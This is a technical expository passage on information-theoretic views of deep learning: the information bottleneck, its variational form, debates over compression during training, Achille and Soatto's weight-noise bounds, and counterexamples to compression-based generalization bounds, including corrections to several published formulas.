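Other methods keep different parts of the message. With labelled data, Alice can send labels instead of inputs, and the third term becomes E[−ln q(yᵢ|z)]. The information bottleneck, which uses labelled data, also leaves the weights out of the message.

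| Method | Weights, once | Encodings, per input | Errors, per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy weights (Hinton and van Camp) | Counted | Free, since Bob has the inputs | In the labels |
| Principal components analysis | Ignored | Limited only by the number of units | In the inputs |
| Autoencoder (Hinton and Zemel) and variational autoencoder | Ignored | Counted | In the inputs |
| Information bottleneck | Ignored | Counted | In the labels |

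### The information bottleneck

An autoencoder has to preserve the whole input, including details that nobody needs. A recording of speech, for example, contains the speaker's accent and the noise of the room as well as the words. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, point out that a transcript takes orders of magnitude fewer bits than the sound itself. The standard theory of lossy compression requires someone to specify in advance how bad each kind of distortion is. Tishby and colleagues instead name a second quantity Y, such as the transcript or a label, and count as relevant whatever helps to predict it. The encoder should then minimise

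I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term is the information that the encoding keeps about the input, and the second rewards information about the label. β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At β = 0 every input gets the same encoding, and as β grows the encodings become more detailed. Since Z depends on the label only through the input, I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

Tishby and colleagues derived the form of the best encoder:

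p(z|x) = p(z) · exp[−β KL(p(y|x)‖p(y|z))] / N(x)

Here N(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. An input x mostly receives encodings whose predictions p(y|z) are close to its label probabilities p(y|x). Two photographs with identical label probabilities therefore get identical distributions over encodings, however different they look. The formula has the same form as Hinton and Zemel's rule, with −ln p(z) + β KL as the energy, but it penalizes poor predictions instead of poor reconstructions.

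The terms p(z) and p(y|z) depend on the encoder. Tishby and colleagues solve for all three by updating them in turn until they stop changing. The method requires a complete table of the probabilities of inputs and labels. It works for small sets of discrete items, and later work extended it to Gaussian variables, but nobody can write down such a table for photographs.

### Why mutual information is a code length

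Bits-back doesn't work for the supervised message because Bob receives encodings and labels but never the inputs. He therefore can't reconstruct the distribution from which Alice drew each encoding or recover her random bits. I(X;Z) is still a code length, by the covering argument.

Suppose half of a large set of photographs show cats and half show dogs, and the encoder outputs one binary digit that names the animal correctly 90 per cent of the time. Sending the digit for one photograph takes a full bit. The digit contains only 0.531 bits of information about the photograph, though, because part of it is noise. For 1,000 photographs, Alice can avoid sending the noise:

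1. Before she sees the photographs, she and Bob use a shared random seed to generate a long numbered list of random strings, each with 1,000 binary digits.
2. Alice looks for a string that names the right animal for about 900 of the photographs. A random string does so with a probability of about 2^−531, so a list somewhat longer than 2^531 almost certainly contains one.
3. She sends the string's number, which takes about 531 bits.

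Bob gets a string that differs from the encoder's own output but has the same statistical relation to the photographs. A decoder that processes one encoding at a time gives the same results on average with either string. For a block of m inputs, the list needs about 2^(m·I(X;Z)) entries, as Sefidgaran and colleagues explain, so the code length approaches I(X;Z) bits per input as m grows. Searching the list would take far too long in practice, as with Qiu and colleagues' code for language models, but the argument depends only on the code length.

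Tishby and colleagues stress that this rate is not the entropy of the encoding, which is 1 bit in the example. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) connects the trade-off to an older coding problem. Alice sees X and sends bits to Bob, who predicts a related quantity Y. His score is the code length of Y under his predictions. The fewest bits per input that let him reach a given score equal the smallest I(X;Z) that the information bottleneck allows for that score.

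### The KL penalty as an upper bound

To compute I(X;Z), one has to know p(z), the distribution of encodings averaged over every possible input. Researchers cannot calculate this average for a neural network, but a fixed prior r(z) can take its place, at a cost:

average of KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)) = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z)‖r(z))

This equation comes from writing the ratio p(z|x)/r(z) as p(z|x)/p(z) times p(z)/r(z) and averaging the logarithm of each factor. The last term is never negative, so the average KL divergence is at least I(X;Z). The two are equal only if the prior r(z) matches the average distribution of the encodings, p(z).

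The KL penalty can be much larger than I(X;Z). Suppose half of the inputs have the encoding from the start of this section, with mean 2 and variance 0.25, and the other half have its mirror image at −2. Each encoding has a KL penalty of 2.32 nats under the standard Gaussian prior. The encoding reveals only which half the input belongs to, so I(X;Z) is about 0.69 nats, or one bit. The other 1.62 nats arise because the prior peaks at 0, where there are almost no encodings. A prior with one peak at 2 and another at −2 would remove them. If all inputs shared the encoding at 2, the KL penalty under the standard Gaussian prior would still be 2.32 nats, although the encoding would reveal nothing about the input.

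### The variational information bottleneck

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, used this upper bound to train networks. They also replaced I(Z;Y) with a quantity they could calculate. A decoder q(y|z) that predicts labels from encodings gives

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − E[−ln q(y|z)]

because an imperfect decoder can only lengthen the code for the labels. H(Y) does not depend on the network, so a lower cross-entropy loss raises this lower bound. The resulting loss for one example is

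−ln q(y|z) + β KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))

Alemi and colleagues attach β to the encoding cost, so a large β now means short encodings, the reverse of its effect in the formula of Tishby and colleagues. One training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder reads an input x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of K numbers.
2. A random number generator supplies a standard Gaussian value ε for each of them, and the encoding is z = μ + σε.
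3. The decoder turns z into label probabilities.
4. The program adds −ln q(y|z) to β times the sum of the K Gaussian KL costs.
5. Backpropagation adjusts the weights of both encoder and decoder to reduce this loss.

The method resembles Bayes by Backprop, but it adds noise to the encoding and gives each weight a single value. Each input has its own KL term in the loss, so there is no KL term for the whole dataset to divide among the batches.

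At β = 1, the average loss is the length of a message that delivers the labels through the encodings. This message cannot be shorter on average than one that sends the labels directly, which takes 2.30 nats per label with ten equally common classes. An encoding contains at least as much information about the input as about the label, so sending it takes at least one nat for each nat it saves on the labels. β must therefore be below 1 to be useful. The information bottleneck then limits how much information about the input reaches the decoder, but it does not minimise the length of the supervised message.

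### What the penalty did for test error

Alemi and colleagues first tried the method on MNIST, with an encoding of 256 numbers and a standard Gaussian prior. They compared it with a network trained without a penalty and with three common remedies for overfitting: dropout, a confidence penalty (which penalizes overly certain predictions), and label smoothing (which moves a little of the target probability to the wrong classes). Gabriel Pereyra and colleagues had already published results for these remedies with the same kind of network.

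| Method | Test error, Alemi and colleagues | Test error, Pereyra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.38% | – |
| Dropout | 1.34% | 1.40% |
| Confidence penalty | 1.36% | 1.17% |
| Label smoothing | 1.40% | 1.23% |
| Variational information bottleneck, β = 0.001 | 1.13% | – |

The new method made 25 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test images than the network without a penalty, but only four fewer than the best earlier result for the confidence penalty. Alemi and colleagues did not claim that their method was the best remedy, and said that showing this would take much more experimentation.

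The error rose steeply when β was above about 0.01, because the encodings carried less than the 3.32 bits needed to identify one of ten digits. When β was very small, the encoder reduced its noise almost to zero and the network overfitted. The results were best when the encodings took roughly 10 to 100 bits per image.

The ImageNet experiment in "Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" started from a large network that already classified 80.4 per cent of the validation images correctly, and trained a new encoder and decoder on the 1,536 numbers in its next-to-last layer. With the penalty on encoding size weighted at β = 0.01, accuracy was 80.12 per cent and the encodings took about 45 bits per image. Without the penalty, accuracy was 78.87 per cent and the encodings took more than 10,000 bits. A version without noise reached 78.75 per cent. The penalty therefore raised accuracy by more than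 a percentage point but did not quite match the original network's accuracy. The original had already learned to discard most irrelevant detail, so the experiment is weaker evidence about learning from raw images.

Short encodings also made the networks harder to fool. Alemi and colleagues altered 30 ImageNet pictures to make a network label them as soccer balls. The attack succeeded on all 30 with the ordinary networks and on 17 with the penalised one. The penalised network also mislabelled the other 13, but not as soccer balls.

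### Does ordinary training shorten encodings?

The variational method shortens encodings because its loss penalizes long ones. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, argued that ordinary training also shortens them, without such a penalty. They trained small networks on 4,096 possible inputs of 12 binary digits each, and estimated I(X;Z) for each layer by sorting every unit's output into 30 bins. The layers gained information about the labels in a short first phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of gradient descent on small batches, and believed that it largely explains why deep networks do not overfit.

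Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the compression phase with the original tanh units, but it disappeared when they used rectified units, whose output has no upper limit. The output of a tanh unit always lies between −1 and 1. As the weights grow, nearly all outputs move to the two extremes and fall into the two outermost bins, so the estimate drops towards one bit per unit. With tanh units, the compression phase also appeared when each training step used the whole dataset, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause it. The networks did discard information about parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, but they did so while fitting the labels, not in a later phase.

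Without binning, a noiseless tanh network gives 4,096 different inputs 4,096 different encodings for almost any choice of weights, so I(X;Z) stays at ln 4,096 = 8.3 nats throughout training. For continuous inputs it is infinite. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, added a little noise to every hidden unit, which made the information finite and barely affected accuracy. In some of these networks the information fell during training, and the fall always followed clustering, in which encodings from the same class move closer together. They also showed that the binned estimates for networks without noise had measured the same clustering.

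Geiger (2020) reviewed the competing studies in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* and found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalization more convincing than the evidence for it. The argument has continued, and *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists results on both sides, including a compression phase in a larger image network trained on CIFAR-10.

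The most careful measurements so far are in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026). The networks' units output only 0 or 1, so the information is finite without bins or added noise, but 10,000 test images give a reliable estimate only for layers of up to about ten units. In wider layers, almost every image produces a different pattern of outputs, and the estimate stays near the logarithm of the number of images whatever the network computes. The paper concludes that many earlier measurements are unreliable for this reason.

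They trained 375 such networks, and in a large majority of the experiments the layers ended training with at least 25 per cent less information about the input than they had at their peak. Compression without an explicit penalty on encodings is therefore common, at least in small binary networks. Shorter encodings went with significantly higher accuracy in four of 19 comparisons across datasets, designs and layers, and with significantly lower accuracy in 12, though two of those 12 involved layers too wide for a reliable estimate. Nothnagel and Geiger point out that an encoding can become shorter by losing irrelevant detail or by losing information that the task requires.

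## How noise in the weights limits the information in the encodings

Ordinary training often shortens a network's encodings, even though its loss contains no penalty on their length. One possible cause is imprecision in the weights, which makes the encodings computed from them imprecise too, so they contain fewer bits about the input. Achille and Soatto turned this idea into a bound, in which a limit on the bits Alice sends once to describe the weights also limits the bits she sends for every new input. They suggested that the bound could explain the compression phase in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiments.

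### One noisy layer

The bound starts from a single layer, z = Wx, in which each unit of the encoding z is a weighted sum of the inputs. Training finds a value ŵ for each weight, and the network multiplies ŵ by a random factor ε, where

ln ε is Gaussian with mean −α/2 and variance α.

The random factor that multiplies each weight is log-normal, so it is always positive. It has mean 1 and standard deviation √(e^α − 1). At α = 0.0625 the noise is about 25 per cent of the weight, whether the weight is 0.1 or 10. The coding prior is again uniform on a logarithmic scale.

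On that scale the posterior is a Gaussian with variance α. Since the prior is flat, only the width of the Gaussian matters, not its position:

KL per weight = −½ ln α + C

The prior leaves the constant C undefined, and Achille and Soatto set it to zero. If I_W is the weight description length of the layer and dim(W) is its number of weights, then

α = exp(−2 · I_W / dim(W))

so each extra bit per weight divides α by four. Achille and Soatto's paper prints the exponent without the factor 2, which contradicts its own formula for the weights.

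The same α also determines how many bits a unit of z contains about the input:

1. Hold the input x fixed. The unit adds up many noisy terms, so its output is roughly Gaussian, with mean Σ ŵⱼxⱼ and variance (e^α − 1) Σ ŵⱼ²xⱼ².
2. Let x vary. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero, they add a variance of S = Σ ŵⱼ²E[xⱼ²] to the output. The noise has an average variance of (e^α − 1)S.
3. For Gaussian quantities, the mutual information is half the logarithm of the total variance divided by the noise variance. S cancels, which leaves

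g(α) = ½ ln [e^α / (e^α − 1)] = −½ ln(1 − e^−α)

Suppose a unit has 100 independent inputs that are each +1 or −1, and every weight is 1 with noise whose standard deviation is 25.4 per cent of the weight. The inputs contribute a variance of 100 and the noise contributes 6.45. The ratio of total variance to noise variance is 16.5, so the unit contains about 2.02 bits about its input. Doubling every weight would double both the signal and the noise, so the amount of information would stay the same.

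More noise therefore means fewer bits in both the weights and the encoding. The function g falls as α rises, although Achille and Soatto call it increasing. It increases with the information in the weights, not with α.

### Total correlation

Most encodings have many units, and some of them may repeat the same information. The total correlation measures this overlap:

TC(z) = KL(p(z) ‖ p(z₁) · p(z₂) · …)

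Total correlation is the average number of extra bits it takes to code the units separately instead of together. Two units that always show the same coin toss have a total correlation of one bit, and independent units have none. Achille and Soatto call an encoding with zero total correlation disentangled.

Each unit has its own weights and so its own noise. Once the input is fixed, the units are independent, and their separate information adds up:

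I(x;z) + TC(z) = Σ I(x;zᵢ)

The left side is the encoding description length under a coding prior that treats the units as independent. It is an instance of the equation that relates the KL penalty of the information bottleneck to mutual information, with TC(z) as the price of the mismatched prior. Combined with the result for one unit, it gives Achille and Soatto's bound:

g(α) ≤ [I(x;z) + TC(z)] / dim(z) ≤ g(α) + c

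Here dim(z) is the number of units, and c is at most one nat and shrinks in proportion to 1/dim(x). The proof covers only the upper limit. The lower limit also holds if the inputs have mean zero, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The lower limit fails for inputs that barely vary around a large mean, because z then contains almost no information about the input, however precise the weights are.

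| Bits per weight | α | Noise as a share of the weight | Bits per unit of z, g(α) | The same with the printed exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 131% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 53% | 1.09 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 25% | 2.02 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.0156 | 13% | 3.01 | 1.54 |

Above about one bit per weight, the number of bits per unit of the encoding almost equals the number of bits per weight. A layer that turns 784 pixels into 30 units has 23,520 weights. At 2 bits each, the weights take about 47,000 bits, which are sent once, and each encoding takes about 61 bits. Cutting the weights to 1 bit each reduces each encoding to about 33 bits. With the exponent as printed, an extra bit per weight would add only about half a bit per unit.

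### Several layers

A later layer has no access to the input except through the layers before it, so it cannot contain more information about the input than any of them. Applying a fixed function such as the rectifier to a layer's output cannot add information either. Achille and Soatto therefore extend the bound to a deep network by taking the narrowest passage. If layer k computes z_(k+1) from z_k with noise level α_k, then

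I(x; z_L) ≤ the smallest value over k of dim(z_(k+1)) · [g(α_k) + 1] nats

Their formula uses dim(z_k), the number of inputs to the layer, instead of the number of outputs, which makes it false for layers with more outputs than inputs. If one input feeds a thousand units, each with its own noise, averaging the units recovers the input almost exactly, even if each unit contains only a few bits about it.

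Suppose one layer turns 784 pixels into 300 units with 0 bits per weight, and the next turns these into 30 units with 3 bits per weight. The first layer limits the information to about 530 bits and the second to about 133, so the bound for the two layers together is 133 bits. The extra nat per unit makes the formula very loose here. Even if the first layer's weights were pure noise, the formula would give a bound of 433 bits for that layer. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the multi-layer bound need not be tight. They expect that in many networks the early layers discard most of the information and the final layers let most of the rest through.

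### Why short encodings ignore irrelevant features

Achille and Soatto want short encodings mainly because they want invariance. They define a nuisance as anything that affects the input but is independent of the label, such as the slant of a handwritten digit or a smudge on the paper. An encoding z is invariant to a nuisance n if I(z;n) = 0.

The result requires a sufficient encoding, one that keeps everything the input reveals about the label, so that I(z;y) = I(x;y). For such an encoding,

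I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y)

The proof takes three steps:

1. The encoder sees the label and the nuisance only through x, so z cannot contain more about the two together than it contains about x: I(z;y,n) ≤ I(z;x).
2. The joint information splits into I(z;n) + I(z;y|n), the information about the nuisance plus the information about the label for someone who already knows the nuisance.
3. Since y and n are independent, knowing n cannot reduce what z reveals about y. The second part is therefore at least I(z;y), which equals I(x;y).

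Suppose the label takes 3.32 bits. If a sufficient encoding contains 20 bits about the image, at most 16.7 of them can be about any nuisance. If it contains only 3.32 bits, it has no information about nuisances. There is also a partial converse, because Achille and Soatto show that the input can always be written as a function of the label and a single nuisance. When the input determines the label, the bits in a sufficient encoding beyond the label's 3.32 are exactly its information about that nuisance.

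*A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) gives the inequality for any encoding, without requiring sufficiency. A constant encoding is a counterexample, because I(z;x) is then zero and the right side is negative. Sufficiency also matters for the link to weights. Noise in the weights can erase information about the label along with the nuisances, so a limit on the weights leads to useful invariance only if the network still solves its task.

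The result lets researchers test for invariance without listing every nuisance, which nobody can do. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) applies it to neural representations of probability, using minimality as a stricter test than checking individual nuisances.

### Tests with hidden digits and faces

Achille and Soatto tested the prediction on MNIST digits partly covered by ten small squares, whose random positions were the nuisance. They trained classifiers with different penalties on the information in the weights, then trained a second network to tell whether a given pattern of squares belonged to a given encoding. If the second network can do no better than guess, the encoding reveals nothing about the squares.

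As the information in the weights fell, the estimated information about the squares also fell, while the information about the digit stayed constant. The estimate was below the theoretical limit and followed a similar curve. But the estimate depends on how well the second network learned its task, and Achille and Soatto give no guarantee of its quality. The first and last layers of the classifier also had no noise.

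A second experiment used one network to recognise 40 attributes of faces and another to reconstruct the photograph from the first network's encoding. With a weak penalty on the weights, the reconstructions kept the original background. With a stronger penalty, the backgrounds and hairstyles differed from the original, but hair colour, sex and expression still matched. The evidence is a small set of pictures rather than a measurement.

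### Where the premises give way

The prior is the first difficulty. It has no finite total, and Neklyudov, Molchanov and colleagues (2017), in *Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise*, show that the KL divergence from it to log-normal noise is infinite. They cut off the prior at a smallest and a largest value. If the logarithms of these values are a and b, and the posterior lies well inside the range, the code length is about

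ln [(b − a) / √(2πeα)]

For weights between 0.001 and 1,000, the first row of the table would then have 1.7 bits per weight instead of 0, not counting the sign. For the whole range of ordinary 32-bit numbers, it would have 5.4 bits. The correction is the same for every weight, so it affects comparisons between networks of different sizes but not between two versions of the same network. It also means that the theory cannot be used to determine when a weight contains no information.

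The undefined constant also causes a problem in training. With log-normal noise, the penalty −½ ln α falls without limit as the noise grows, while the loss of a useless network stays finite. Neklyudov and colleagues point out that, in their own model with noisy units, the best total score is therefore at infinite noise, where the network has learned nothing. Achille and Soatto used Gaussian noise in the experiment with hidden digits, and the penalty for Gaussian noise has a lower limit.

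Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, object to the prior on broader grounds. They prove that it generally leads to a posterior whose probabilities have no finite total, so the usual MDL argument cannot explain why methods that use this prior work. Cutting off the prior's range does not solve the problem. In their example with one weight and one observation, the posterior mean of the weight tends to zero, to any chosen positive number or to infinity, depending on how the range widens. They suggest treating the KL term simply as a penalty that practitioners may scale as they like. Part of this criticism does not apply to Achille and Soatto, because they define the noisy weights as the result of training, not as an approximation to a Bayesian posterior.

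A second weak premise is that the inputs are uncorrelated. If the 100 inputs in the earlier example are copies of one Gaussian number instead of independent, most of the noise in the weights averages out, and the unit contains more than 5 bits about its input instead of 2. This exceeds the supposed limit even with the extra nat. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and so are many of the hidden units that feed later layers. Achille and Soatto's exact formula for one layer includes these correlations, and the information it gives still falls as α rises. However, the values in the table do not apply to real images.

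The assumption of linearity is less of a problem, because the nonlinear step after each layer can only remove information. The chain argument does not apply directly to networks with skip connections, though one can apply it to whole blocks of layers.

### Networks whose weights have no noise

The assumption that the weights are noisy is the hardest to defend, because the weights are fixed numbers once ordinary training ends, and a fixed network's encoding of a continuous input generally contains infinitely many bits about it. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, by Achille, Paolini and Soatto, instead treats the noise as hypothetical and considers how much could be added to the trained weights without raising the training loss much. For a coding prior P, the information in the weights at level β is the KL(Q‖P) of the noise distribution Q that minimises E_Q[training loss]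 + β · KL(Q‖P). A smaller β puts more weight on accuracy and gives a longer description, so each network has a curve of values as β varies.

With Gaussian noise and a very wide prior, the best noise has covariance βF⁻¹, where F is the Fisher information matrix. F measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to changes in its weights, and it depends on the inputs but not on their true labels. When the network fits its data well, F is close to the curvature of the loss, so the best noise is similar to the noise that Bayes by Backprop learns.

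The effective information in an encoding is the mutual information between x and the encoding that the network would produce with this noise. It excludes details of the input that survive only in digits the noise would erase. This fits the observation that one can often reconstruct an image from a classifier's last layer, although the classifier needs only the label. The three researchers accept that such detail may remain, but argue that the trained classifier has no access to it. A different decoder might still recover it, so effective information describes only what this network uses.

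To connect the two quantities, they approximate the noisy encoding as a Gaussian with covariance βJF⁻¹Jᵀ, where J contains the derivatives of the encoding with respect to the weights. If G contains its derivatives with respect to the input, the Fisher information that the encoding has about the input is

(1/β) · Gᵀ (JF⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹ G

The middle of the published formula has JFJᵀ where it should have (JF⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹. For one unit with J = (1, 1) and two weights with Fisher information 100 and 1, the correct expression is about 0.99 and the published one is 101. Most of the noise comes from the less precise weight, but the published expression depends mostly on the more precise one. The conclusion still holds, because reducing F in every direction also reduces the correct expression.

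Converting this sensitivity into bits is harder. The approximation used assumes that an encoding almost determines the input that produced it, but many inputs can produce the same invariant encoding. The approximation also fails when the encoding has fewer dimensions than the input, because the determinant in the formula is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The argument therefore supports a claim about sensitivity better than one about code length.

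The experiments in the paper measure information only in the weights. In a one-parameter model estimating the average of 100 numbers, the information in the weight was 4,000 to 5,000 nats under the best Gaussian prior, while the mutual information between the data and the weight was about 4 nats. Training on smaller batches lowered both. An image network trained on CIFAR-10 also had lower total Fisher information when trained with smaller batches or on fewer classes.

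### Sensitivity to weights and sensitivity to inputs

A related argument does not assume noise, even hypothetically. A layer multiplies weights by inputs, so if changing the first-layer weights has little effect on a network's output, changing the inputs must also have little effect, unless the weights are large compared with the inputs. For f = wx, with w = 2 and x = 4, the derivative with respect to the weight is 4 and the derivative with respect to the input is 2, which is w/x times as large.

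*A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) uses this relation to show that flat minima limit a network's sensitivity, meaning how far its outputs move when its inputs change slightly. The proof assumes a squared-error loss close to zero. When Chen and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10, sharpness and sensitivity fell together late in training. Among 181 pretrained vision transformers, flatter models were generally less sensitive, with some clusters of exceptions, but this pattern appeared only after they adjusted for the sizes of weights and inputs. Bounds that use only one layer's weights were sometimes negatively correlated with the sensitivity they limit. Flatter networks did not always have better test accuracy, and Chen and colleagues conclude that flatness measures compression of the encodings more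 directly than it measures generalization.

In *Activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks reveals two co-determinants for generalization*, Feng, Zhang and Tu (2022) found that a change of any size in a unit's input can be replaced exactly by a change in its weights. For example, if a unit has weights (1, 2) and its input changes from (1, 1) to (1, 2), its output rises from 3 to 5. Keeping the old input and changing the weights to (2, 3) has the same effect. A test input can therefore be treated as a nearby training input seen through slightly different weights, and the extra test loss can be calculated from the training loss around the solution. This extra loss depends on both the sharpness of the minimum and the spread of the equivalent weight changes, which grows with the size of the weights, so a flat minimum is not enough for good generalization.

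*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reshaped the hidden encodings of a digit classifier without changing how it classified the training set. Any link between weights and encodings must therefore depend on the particular weights, not just on the labels the network gives its training examples.

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, trained a ten-unit encoding on top of 500 recurrent units with fixed connections to predict the next value of a chaotic time series. They repeated this with many settings of the fixed units. The encodings became nearly independent of those settings early in training, and half of this change was complete by about the eighth pass through the data. A second kind of compression, in which the encoding predicts its own future better than the separate units do, reached half of its rise only at about the fortieth pass. They measured independence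 from the settings of the fixed units, not the bits that trained weights hold about a dataset, so the result does not test Achille and Soatto's bound.

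## Why short encodings alone do not prevent overfitting

Under Achille and Soatto's bound, noisy weights that take few bits produce encodings that also take few bits. But when the encoder is learned, short encodings can come from weights that take many bits, so a penalty on the encodings alone is not enough to prevent overfitting.

### The conjectured bound

In 2019 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, Amichai Painsky and Naftali Tishby proposed a bound on the generalization gap that depends exponentially on the information in the encodings. Shwartz-Ziv (2022), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, reprints their paper. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, state the conjecture like this, with I(X;Z) in bits and a probability of at least 1 − δ:

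gap ≤ √[(2^I(X;Z) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

With 60,000 training examples, δ = 0.05 and 10-bit encodings, the gap would be at most 9.3 percentage points. Shortening the encodings by one bit would lower the limit to 6.6 points, about as much as doubling the number of examples would. At 17 bits the limit is vacuous because it exceeds 100 points. Alemi and colleagues got their best MNIST results with encodings of roughly 10 to 100 bits, so the formula would give a non-vacuous limit only for the shortest of them.

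The exponential can be understood through the Occam bound. Suppose a noiseless encoder sorts all inputs into k equally likely groups, so that I(X;Z) = log₂ k. For yes-or-no labels, a decoder is a table with one label per group, which Alice can send in k = 2^I(X;Z) bits. Using k as the description length in the Occam bound gives almost the same formula as the conjecture.

This derivation tacitly assumes that the encoder is fixed before anyone sees the training data. A table of k labels is a complete description only if Bob already has the encoder and can work out which inputs belong to which group. If training also determines the groups, Alice has to describe them too, and the conjectured bound does not count those bits.

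### The lookup encoder

Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, showed with a counterexample that the premise is necessary. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, each labeled 0 or 1 by a coin toss. The training set contains 1,000 of them. Training produces an encoder that is a lookup table that outputs the label of each training input and 0 for every other input. The decoder uses the encoder's output as its prediction.

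This encoder outputs 1 for only about 500 of the million inputs. Because it has no noise, I(X;Z) equals the entropy of its output:

0.0005 · log₂ 2,000 + 0.9995 · log₂ (1/0.9995) = 0.0062 bits

The network gets every training label right and half of the new ones wrong, so the gap is 50 points. Under the conjecture, it could be at most 4.8 points. With a billion possible inputs instead of a million, I(X;Z) would be even closer to zero, but the gap would still be 50 points.

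The encoder itself takes many bits to describe, and the length of the encodings leaves these out. If Bob already has the 1,000 training inputs, Alice needs 1,000 bits to tell him the labels that the encoder stores. If he does not, she has to specify which 500 of the million inputs produce a 1, and that takes about 6,200 bits. Bounds that count the information in the weights therefore allow a large gap between training and test error. Even with only the 1,000 bits for the labels, Xu and Raginsky's bound on this gap is 59 percentage points. I(X;Z) barely reflects the memorized labels because it averages over all possible inputs, and the training inputs are a tiny share of them. Their encodings look unusual only when compared with those of an equal number of new inputs.

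Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues specify the encoder's output only for training inputs. Those encodings contain one bit, which is all there is to know about the label, so the encoder is an optimal solution to the information bottleneck problem calculated from the training data. The variational information bottleneck also averages its loss over the training examples, so a lookup table gets the same score as an encoder that has learned a real rule and produces the same outputs on those examples.

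The example disproves a guarantee, but it does not show that networks trained on real labels work like lookup tables. Networks can work that way, since the networks of Blier and Ollivier and those of Achille and Soatto memorized random labels under ordinary training.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues attribute the problem to the encoder's freedom. An unrestricted encoder with just two possible outputs can reproduce any binary labelling of any set of distinct inputs, so limiting the number or entropy of its outputs does not limit what it can memorize. Earlier theorems on the information bottleneck, by Ohad Shamir and colleagues in 2010 and Matías Vera and colleagues in 2018, do hold for learned encoders, but they avoid this counterexample only because they contain a constant larger than the number of possible inputs. The number of examples they require grows with the square of that constant, so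 a million possible inputs require well over a trillion examples. A training set that large contains practically every possible input, which leaves almost no unseen inputs to misclassify.

As one remedy, Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues suggest training the encoder without labels, so that it cannot store them. The decoder can still overfit if it is trained on the same inputs as the encoder. For example, the encoder could give each of the 1,000 training inputs its own code and all other inputs a shared one. I(X;Z) would then be 0.021 bits, but the decoder could memorize a label for each training input's code. The encoder therefore has to be trained on a separate sample of unlabelled inputs.

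### Rare inputs

The conjectured formula is too optimistic even for a fixed encoder, because entropy is an average. A low-entropy distribution can still contain a huge number of rare outcomes, each with its own label to learn.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues construct a distribution in which one input has a probability of 99 per cent and the other 1 per cent is spread evenly over about 2^92 rare inputs. The entropy is only one bit, so the inputs can serve as their own short encodings. Suppose the rare inputs have random labels and the training set has a million examples. About 10,000 of these are rare, and almost certainly all different. A decoder that memorizes them makes no training errors but gets 0.5 per cent of new examples wrong. The conjecture would limit this gap between training and test error to 0.17 percentage points.

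They also prove a bound that does hold for fixed encoders. If H is the entropy of the decoder's input in bits, the gap is at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ when

n ≥ [2^(6H/ε) + log(1/δ)] / ε²

The proof leaves out the rarest inputs, those whose codes are longer than H/ε bits. By Markov's inequality, their total probability is at most ε. At most 2^(H/ε) inputs remain, and a decoder is a table that assigns a label to each. The factor 6 comes from dividing the error among several steps.

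The bound confirms that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the entropy, but the ε in the exponent makes it useless in practice. For one bit of entropy and a gap of 10 points, the bound requires about 10^20 examples, while the conjecture would require 285. The distribution with 2^92 rare inputs shows that no proof can remove this dependence on ε.

The argument for the conjecture was that large inputs are "typical", meaning that nearly all of them have about the same probability, 2^−H. The theorem behind this applies to ever longer sequences, whose entropy grows without limit. An input with many parts but limited entropy may not be typical. For example, if each pixel in an image of about a billion pixels is lit with a probability of one in a billion, the average code length is 31 bits. But 37 per cent of such images have no lit pixel and take 1.4 bits, 37 per cent have one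 and take 31 bits, and the other 26 per cent have more than one and take 61 bits or more.

### Counting the encoder's bits too

Kawaguchi and colleagues offer two theorems in reply to these problems. They assume that the sets of possible inputs and possible encoders are finite, as they are on a digital computer. The first theorem is for an encoder that does not depend on the training data:

gap ≤ G₃ · √[(I(X;Z|Y) · ln 2 + G₂) / n] + G₁ / √n

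Here I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y) is the information about the input that an encoding contains beyond the label. If a digit classifier's encodings contain 20 bits about the input, of which 3.32 identify the digit, I(X;Z|Y) is 16.7 bits. Unlike I(X;Z), it can fall to zero without the encoding losing information about the label. It also appears directly under the root instead of in an exponent. The G terms depend on the network, the loss and the data.

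This theorem applies when developers train an encoder on a large public collection of images and then fit only the decoder to their own data. The second theorem covers an encoder trained on the same data as the decoder. The expression under the root becomes

[I(X;Z|Y) + I(encoder;S)] · ln 2 + other terms, all divided by n

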